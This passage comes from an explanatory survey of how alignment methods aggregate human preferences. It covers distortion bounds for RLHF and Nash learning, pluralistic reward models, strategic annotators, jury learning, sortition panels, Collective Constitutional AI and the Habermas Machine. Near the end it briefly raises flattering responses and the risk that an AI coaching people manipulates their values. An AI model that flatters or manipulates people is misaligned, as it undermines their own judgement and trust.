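Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to chance. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that always produce a ranking. Under maximal lotteries, exact clones of a response cannot take probability from other responses. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose that X narrowly loses to Y, and Y gets all the probability. A version of X with one better word might narrowly beat both,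 and it would then get all the probability. Procaccia and colleagues designed their weighted reward learning to prevent this.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

Defenders of a voting rule usually point to its properties, but it can also be judged by how well off it leaves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge RLHF and Nash learning this way in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and that utilities are comparable between people. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people may get only a third of the achievable average utility.

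The method takes only comparisons as input. Gölz and colleagues assume that an annotator chooses response x over response y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that annotator's utility and η measures how reliably choices follow utilities. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to each person separately, whereas RLHF fits one such model to everybody.

Errors in people's choices help here because they carry some information about how strongly people feel. Someone who slightly prefers x to y will choose y fairly often, while someone who strongly prefers x will rarely do so. In the older theory of distortion, voters never err, and the Borda count's distortion is infinite.

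But the information is incomplete, because σ flattens out as the utility gap grows. With η = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%, while a gap of 1 raises it only to 99%. Suppose a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from response X and 0 from every other response, while the rest get 0 from X and 0.1 from every other response. X then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other response. X has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but if each annotator makes only one comparison, no rule can identify X as better, even with unlimited comparisons.

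With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this. The proof is short. No policy beats the Nash policy, so the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. The formula is the ratio between the steepest slope of σ, at a gap of zero, and its average slope up to a gap of 1. It limits how much utility can lie behind a given win rate, so the best policy can be better only by that factor.

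Without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, RLHF gives all the probability to the Borda winner. The proof for RLHF compares both the winner and the best response with an average response from the data, so the factor applies twice and the upper bound is the square of the formula.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 0.5 more | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
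|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 92% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for RLHF lies between the last two columns. For large η, it is at least about η, which is roughly twice the figure for Nash learning.

With the penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to policies that stay equally close to the original. RLHF can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η. For example, when η = 10, there might be three responses, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 0.1 from X, nothing from Y and 1 from Z, but one person in 5,000 gets 1 from Y and nothing from X or Z. Both X and Y almost always lose to Z, but Y loses slightly less often because its few supporters nearly always choose it. If the data consist almost entirely of comparisons with Z, the reward model therefore scores Y above X. If the original model also almost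 never produces Z, the penalty prevents the trained policy from switching to Z, and the policy favours Y over X, even though Y's average utility is 500 times lower. Nash learning would use the direct comparison between X and Y, in which 73% of choices favour X.

This happens only if Z appears more than 20,000 times as often as X or Y in the comparisons, which is far from ordinary practice. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in the more realistic case where the compared responses come from the original model. Haghtalab later co-wrote a 2026 paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", which Halpern and colleagues cite, so the exponential result may be too pessimistic. All these bounds are proved for worst cases. They cover one prompt at a time and assume that training can produce any policy, and Gölz and colleagues ran no training experiments.

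Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare the answers of two anonymous models. It ranks the models with the same Bradley-Terry fit, so the top model could be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. The Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can be unlimited when the two members of a pair are not drawn independently.

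A good average can also hide a badly served group, which is the subject of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026).

### What a second comparison adds

Suppose that annotators choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and each is chosen half the time. The annotators may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the blunt answer and half the gentle one. If each annotator makes one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

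A second comparison can distinguish annotators who are indifferent from those with strong, stable tastes. Each annotator sees another prompt, again with a blunt and a gentle answer. Indifferent annotators will pick the same style both times in about half of cases, while those with strong tastes will nearly always do so. Asking about the same pair twice is less useful, since people may just repeat their first answer.

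This matters most to a developer who wants to maximise something other than total utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities prefers the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. They cite two 2026 papers which found that one comparison per annotator is not enough to identify the response such a rule should choose. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out which types of annotator exist and how common each is. A developer can then maximise any measure of welfare. Asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to choose, can also reveal more than a single choice between two responses.

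These are theorems about simplified models, in which people's tastes depend on known features of the responses. In a similar setting, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that maximising welfare is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large.

Asking each annotator a second question takes little extra effort, but developers have to record which answers came from the same person and train with a method that uses this record. Standard RLHF and Nash learning both pool all the comparisons regardless of who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound applies to both methods, however many comparisons each annotator makes.

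### Several answers instead of one

When there are only two possible responses, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the one that more annotators prefer, however narrow the majority, unless a penalty prevents this. Kim and colleagues instead want each response's probability to be at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first.

Drawing one annotator's ballot at random would achieve this exactly, but pairwise data do not reveal the shares. If half the annotators rank three responses A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A, every comparison splits evenly and nobody puts B first. Every comparison also splits evenly if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, but then half the annotators put B first and nobody puts A first.

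The comparisons still limit how many people can rank each option first. Anyone who ranks B first must prefer it to both A and C. Only 9 people prefer B to A, so at most 9 can rank B first. By the same reasoning, at most 6 can rank A first and at most 5 can rank C first. Since the first places on the 19 ballots must add up to 19, B has at least 8, A at least 5 and C at least 4. The true numbers are 8 for B, 6 for A and 5 for C.

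Kim and colleagues work out which shares are possible and build a policy from them. They prove that the policy is monotonic, respects unanimous preferences and has a guaranteed degree of proportionality. Developers can adjust a setting to move the policy gradually from proportional probabilities towards always choosing the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues tested the method on recommendation tasks and on training language models, but do not present it as part of a deployed system.

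Proportionality depends only on first choices, so it shares a weakness with the random ballot. If 5% of annotators rank a harmful answer first, about 5% of users may get it, even if everyone else ranks it last. Proportional probabilities make more sense for film suggestions than for questions about safe doses of medicine.

Another approach trains several reward models. Developers usually sort annotators into groups, by demographics or past choices, and train one model per group. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no groups, called pairwise calibrated rewards, which four of them published in 2025. The method searches for a small set of reward models that disagree with one another as often as the annotators do. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, models with about 70% of the total weight should score the preferred response higher.

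Three reward models come close to matching the 19 ballots if they rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with weights of 30%, 45% and 25% respectively.

| Choice | Annotators | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 53% | 38% | 55% |
| B over C | 74% | 59% | 75% |
| C over A | 68% | 54% | 70% |

Each of the three models is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine them. A developer can train one policy on each model and then show users several answers, draw a policy at random, or pick the policy that best fits what a user has asked for. The models may not correspond to real groups of people, because different sets of rankings can produce the same comparisons. Halpern and colleagues do not mention a deployed system that uses the method.

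### Annotators who misreport

None of these rules always gives annotators a reason to be honest. Under a maximal lottery on the 19 ballots, B has a 41% chance of winning. If one of the B-C-A voters claims to prefer C to B, B's margin over C falls from 9 to 7, and the lottery gives A and B 47% each and C 7%. By ranking B, their favourite, below C, the voter has made B more likely to win and A, their last choice, less likely.

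When annotators give ratings, the simplest way to manipulate the result is to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the annotator's 3. If the developer uses the median instead, the result is 6 either way. The median is strategy-proof for annotators who want a response's final rating to be as close as possible to their own.

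But annotators may care more about which response wins. Suppose one annotator rates X at 6 and Y at 7, a second rates X at 4 and Y at 5, and a third rates X at 8 and Y at 5. The medians are 6 for X and 5 for Y, so X wins. If the first annotator reports 0 for X instead, X's median drops to 4 and Y, which that annotator prefers, wins.

The median also ignores strength of feeling. If ten of 19 annotators rate a response at 6 and the other nine rate it at 0, its median is 6 but its average is 3.2. It therefore beats a response that all 19 rate at 5 when responses are ranked by median.

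Full protection against strategic voting can reduce average utility much more. Gibbard proved that, with three or more responses, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous preferences must choose the favourite of an annotator drawn at random. Suppose that each of 19 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, and that a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. The random draw always picks somebody's favourite, so the average utility is 1/19, about 17 times less than the compromise's 0.9. This factor grows in proportion to the number of annotators.

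Kim and colleagues' method limits how much probability a group can win for its favourite by misreporting, though it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The limit rises with the group's true share of the annotators, and a group can be sure of getting its favourite every time only if it includes everybody. The limit also depends on two constants. With the strictest constants, a group of 10% can get at most 10% of the probability, but if both constants are one half, the same group could get up to 55%.

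A limit based on a group's share works only if developers can count people correctly. Conitzer and colleagues point out that online voters may take part several times under different accounts. A campaign that opens enough accounts could make a small group look large, even if it reports every preference truthfully.

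## Juries and public panels for deciding how AI behaves

Four designs begin by choosing who decides, as a court does when it summons a jury, whereas a voting rule for human feedback takes the annotators as given. Jury learning and sortition-weighted RLHF choose whose past judgements a system should follow. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public vote on written principles for a model. The Habermas Machine drafts statements that people with different opinions might all accept.

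### Seats on a predicted jury

Online platforms use AI classifiers to find abusive comments. To train one, developers usually pay several people to label each comment and keep the majority's label, so the largest group of annotators decides what counts as abuse. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose labels count.

They used 107,620 social media comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment and 17,280 annotators in all. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. The method works like this:

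1. The developer allots 12 seats, for example six to women and six to men.
2. For each new comment, a model predicts how every annotator would rate it, using the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
3. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit them, and averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the juries' averages, along with how much the juries differed.

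If the task is to choose a label instead of a rating, each jury decides by majority.

A court draws only one jury, so the verdict depends partly on who happens to be drawn. Drawing many juries and taking the most common verdict removes most of that luck. If 60% of the annotators eligible for each seat would call a comment toxic, a single jury of 12 has a majority for "toxic" only 67% of the time, but over a large number of draws "toxic" is almost certain to be the most common verdict. The outcome then depends almost entirely on how the developer allots the seats.

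The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a result. Suppose women would give a comment an average rating of 1.3 and men 0.8, and the platform removes comments rated above 1. A jury of six women and six men would average 1.05, so the platform would remove the comment. If two of the women's seats went to men, the average would fall to 0.97 and the comment would stay.

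Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment. The standard classifier was less accurate for Black annotators (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. For 550 groups of ten annotators, its error in predicting the group's average was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

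Because one model predicts every juror's response, the errors in its predictions can be correlated. If the model fails to detect sarcasm in a comment, drawing more juries won't help. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median protects against a few badly predicted jurors but less against errors that affect nearly all of them.

They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the results. In the original data, 74% of people were White. The moderators gave non-White jurors about three quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share in the data, and gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times theirs. These juries changed the outcome for 14% of comments. No answer key exists for checking whether the changes were improvements, because people disagree about the right answers.

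One objection to predicted juries is that their jurors never deliberate. An annotator might change her rating on learning that a harmless-looking phrase is a slur in another country, but nobody on a predicted jury can tell her. But predicted jurors also don't give in to a majority or start a cascade, and a platform can't convene real juries for millions of comments. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, the platform uses predicted juries to choose which comments human moderators should look at first, so people still make the decisions.

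### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers who don't want to allot seats can keep every annotator's rating instead of reducing the ratings to a majority label. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's responses to prompts about gender. An average of about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses for toxicity on a five-point scale. They then fine-tuned seven models on five versions of these ratings and measured how much toxicity fell after fine-tuning.

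| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging did about as well, even though it also replaces several ratings with one. The advantage therefore seems to come from letting every rating affect the result, not from keeping the disagreement visible. If three people give ratings of 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 whatever the third person thinks, while the average rounds to 2. The poor result for requiring full agreement may partly reflect a lack of data, since people disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses.

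The choice of raters mattered less than how their ratings were combined. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035, about half the difference between averaging and majority voting.

The scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The researchers chose lower toxicity as a goal, but a model could become less toxic without coming closer to what its raters as a whole wanted. The study therefore doesn't show which way of handling disagreement represents people best.

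### A panel drawn by lot

The moderators' juries gave extra seats to people whom online abuse often targets. Citizens' assemblies usually try to seat each group in proportion to its share of the population, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies the same idea to annotators. Its data come from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with language models that includes details about the people who rated the responses.

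The 145-person panel had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on figures for American adults. A group that makes up 20% of adults had to fill between 18% and 22% of the panel. Many possible panels could meet these quotas, so a lottery chose among them. The lottery was designed to make the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, to avoid leaving anyone with almost no chance.

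The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. For the "Soft Panel", they trained on everyone's choices but weighted each person by their chance of selection. In both methods, making more comparisons doesn't give a person more influence.

Averaged over all possible draws, the two methods have the same training objective. Someone with a 20% chance of selection would be on a fifth of the panels drawn, with the same influence as any other member each time. Over many draws, that person would have a fifth of the influence of someone who was always selected, which is the weight the Soft Panel gives them.

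The researchers trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the models against 75 principles that a different sample of Americans had approved for an AI model. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows the training data and how the models ranked.

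| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |
| No training on comparisons | – | – | – | 5 |

The order was the same at all three model sizes. With 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel's model beat the model trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, while the Soft Panel's model beat it only 52.0% of the time.

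This gap is a reason for caution, because if matching the population improved the models, the Soft Panel should have gained about as much as the Hard Panel. Sana and colleagues suggest that the fairness of the lottery may explain why the Hard Panel beat PRISM's own subset, but the Soft Panel relies on the same lottery. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets had to be reused, and the ranking also follows how often training repeated each comparison. The researchers retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps and found the same order, which makes repetition a less likely explanation. The Hard Panel's result may also be due to luck, since the main experiment drew only one such panel. Drawing several would help to settle the question.

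The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members were recorded as being in the United States, because the researchers needed people from other countries to fill the quotas. Since each quota covers only one attribute, a panel could have the right share of women and the right share of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

### Principles chosen by the public

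The 75 principles came from an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic itself had compiled the existing "constitution", the list of principles behind its Constitutional AI method, from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public produce a second constitution and trained a separate model on each.

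The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography but all had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant, offensive or meaningless, which left 275.

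Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the proportion of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the proportion of the second group that did. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group has 90% support overall but scores 0.70. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement would get into the constitution and the more popular one would not.

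This gives the smaller group some protection, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description is reasonable when there are only two groups. A statement scores 0.90 and passes easily if 5% of each group object strongly and everyone else agrees.

The researchers took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most friendly".

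About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The two models scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers matched the opinions of groups across the American political spectrum less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion.

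People who compared the two models found little difference in helpfulness. Their ratings of harm differed by a barely significant amount, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model was less harmful, because the paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

These tests don't show whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each principle, and Huang and colleagues acknowledged they had no direct measure of this.

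The voting also didn't settle what a model should do when principles conflict. The public's constitution includes principles favouring both the friendliest response and the most objective one. If someone shows the model a bad business plan, the friendliest response may not be the most objective. Participants voted on each principle separately, so their votes don't show which they would put first. A group can approve every principle without agreeing on what they imply together, as can also happen when majorities vote on connected questions one at a time.

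Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody must still exercise discretion when principles conflict. Sana and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who argue similarly that annotators have wide discretion over which output counts as "better" or "safer". Developers could ask the public to vote on difficult cases or rank the principles, but rankings bring back majority cycles, and no list of cases will cover every conflict.

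The scoring method makes this problem worse in one respect. Statements that divide the two groups get low scores and tend to drop out, so the constitution contains mostly uncontroversial principles. Participants agreed about most statements, but a developer most needs a fair procedure for the disputed questions, and this method tends to produce no instruction on those.

### Drafting a statement for the group

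The Habermas Machine lets people explain their views instead of only voting on short statements. Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
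2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
4. The participants rank the drafts they see and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements in light of the criticisms. Participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

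Each question takes about 15 minutes. The method resembles a proposal by Conitzer and colleagues to simulate a vote each time a user asks a question, but here the real voters can correct the result.

Accurate predictions matter because participants can't choose a draft they never see. Suppose the 19 ballots were predicted rankings of three drafts. The Schulze method would choose B. But suppose the model had wrongly predicted that four of the eight B-C-A voters preferred A to C. A would then beat both other drafts by 10 to 9 and win, even though it was those four people's last choice. Tessler and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, making their votes less reliable. The researchers suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

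The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred them at just over 56%. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority somewhat more weight than that.

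The team got similar results with a representative British sample. Tessler and colleagues explain that the 2,110 people whose answers trained the system were instead a convenience sample from a crowdsourcing platform, with too few people over 65, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as representative.

Critics question whether this is deliberation. Participants never speak to each other, which protects them from social pressure but also means they don't build trust or answer each other's arguments. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe (2025) objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which doesn't treat consensus as a goal to steer discussion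 towards.

Tessler and colleagues accept that something may be lost, but argue that the importance of trust between participants depends on the purpose. Trust may be essential for resolving a conflict but less so for agreeing on the text of a document. Writing rules for an AI model is more like agreeing on a document, though people who distrust each other may not accept the rules for long.

A statement that everyone accepts may also have little content. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups but expect that larger groups could get short, bland ones. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters together. Participants could check the result at every level.

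Dividing people into groups can let a minority decide the final vote. If each level decided by simple majority, 216 people out of 1,000 could carry it, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine looks for common ground rather than just counting majorities, which reduces this danger, but whoever assigns people to tables could still affect the outcome.

Later work has tried to reduce the effort required of participants. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people who use an AI mediator must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it gives each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's post about this approach, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, agents propose and rank statements, a process the post compares to a popularity contest that favours bland statements nobody objects to.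 The objection to jury learning also applies here, because people who delegate the discussion no longer hear the arguments that might have changed their minds.

### Who sets the terms

In all four designs, the organisers decide a lot before anyone votes. Whoever allots the seats on a predicted jury can often choose its verdict. The quotas for the sortition panel didn't include political views, so a panel could match the American public on all seven attributes and still lean heavily towards one party. In the constitutional experiment, the researchers removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do this. They also made the new constitution about as long as the existing one, though they acknowledge that no cut-off was clearly right.

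*Computing Consensus* (2026) makes a broader criticism of the technologists behind Polis, arguing that when they claim AI can save democracy, they also promote a particular idea of what democracy is. On Polis, for instance, people take part by reacting to short statements, and those who think democracy requires answering one another's reasons may not recognise this as democratic.

Defenders can reply that somebody has to make these choices under any method, and that ordinary training hides them. A standard toxicity classifier also has a jury, in effect, and in Gordon and colleagues' data that jury was 74% White, though nobody had decided it should be. Stating openly who is on the jury at least lets people object. Organisers can also share the decision, as in one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, where members of an online community try out different juries and agree on one. Huang and colleagues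 doubt that the 21 statements they supplied at the start affected the result much, since participants soon added many more.

This is a good defence of making the choices openly, but none of these four designs obliges a developer to use the result, whereas a court has to accept a jury's acquittal. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which in 2023 paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI, raises the same issue. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams, concluded that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps organised from outside the technology industry.

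Tessler and colleagues describe how public discussion changed the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, critics objected to the rules, which relied on how long a patient had waited and how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Patients, doctors and other members of the public took part in several rounds of consultation. The new algorithm weighs ten variables, and medical practitioners and patient groups have praised it. The process took 20 years, which is far too slow for rules about AI models that developers replace every few months.

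### Whose judgements count

Before combining people's views, the organisers have to decide who has standing, meaning whose views count. The constitutional experiment consulted only American adults who had heard of generative AI. The researchers excluded people who hadn't heard of it because an earlier trial without this restriction had produced poor data. But a person who has never used a chatbot may still be affected by one, for example when an employer uses it to sort job applications. People in other countries had no vote either, though many use models from American companies.

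Jury learning and sortition also differ on whether everyone should count equally. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a news site gives four of the 12 seats to women when an article is about women's issues. Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority helps separate two possible reasons for this. One is that women may be better at recognising misogyny, so their extra seats would make the answer more accurate, which the organisers could test. The other is that misogyny harms women most, so the seats would protect their interests whether or not they made the answer more accurate. The second reason is harder to limit, because most decisions affect some people more than others and someone has to judge by how much.

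Equal representation has a different weakness, since demographic groups are a poor guide to what individuals think. When Gordon and colleagues' model was given only an annotator's demographic groups, its average error was 0.81, not much better than the standard classifier's 0.90. Adding each person's own ratings reduced it to 0.61. Ali and colleagues also found considerable disagreement within every group they compared. Sana and colleagues accept that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A panel that matches the population on seven attributes is probably more representative than a group of volunteers, but it may still miss an opinion that is unrelated to any of them.

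### What to ask people for

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect, however fairly a rule combines them. An annotator may choose a flattering response over an accurate one but say, if asked, that she wants honest answers. Other preferences are sincere but seem irrelevant. Suppose Ben wants a shared chatbot to tell Ann crude jokes because she hates them. A voting rule counts this preference like any other, though it hardly entitles him to a say in how the chatbot treats her.

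The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that developers should align AI with principles that people widely regard as fair, even if they disagree about morality. On this view, developers should ask what people could justify to one another. Voting on principles comes closer to this than choosing between two responses, because a principle has to apply to everyone. Deliberation comes closer still, because people have to give reasons.

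Supporters of preference data can answer that principles are vague. People who all want a model to be "respectful" may choose different responses when they see examples. A choice between two responses at least shows what someone wants in a particular case. Someone also has to decide which claims are fair, and if developers do, they may impose their own values in the name of fairness.

The two kinds of input may overlap more than this argument suggests. In Sana and colleagues' experiment, models trained on one group's comparisons became better at following principles that another group had approved. This is encouraging, but an AI model judged the results, and most of the principles were uncontroversial.

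Researchers can also help people work out what they think before recording their views. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes a system that uses a language model to guide each person through a reflective conversation about how an AI system should behave. A reward model based on the conversation predicted that person's judgements more accurately than one built without the reflection, especially when people's values differed. But a conversation can change people's values as well as reveal them. Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching by an AI system carries a risk of manipulation, and the developer of the model may have an interest in how people answer.
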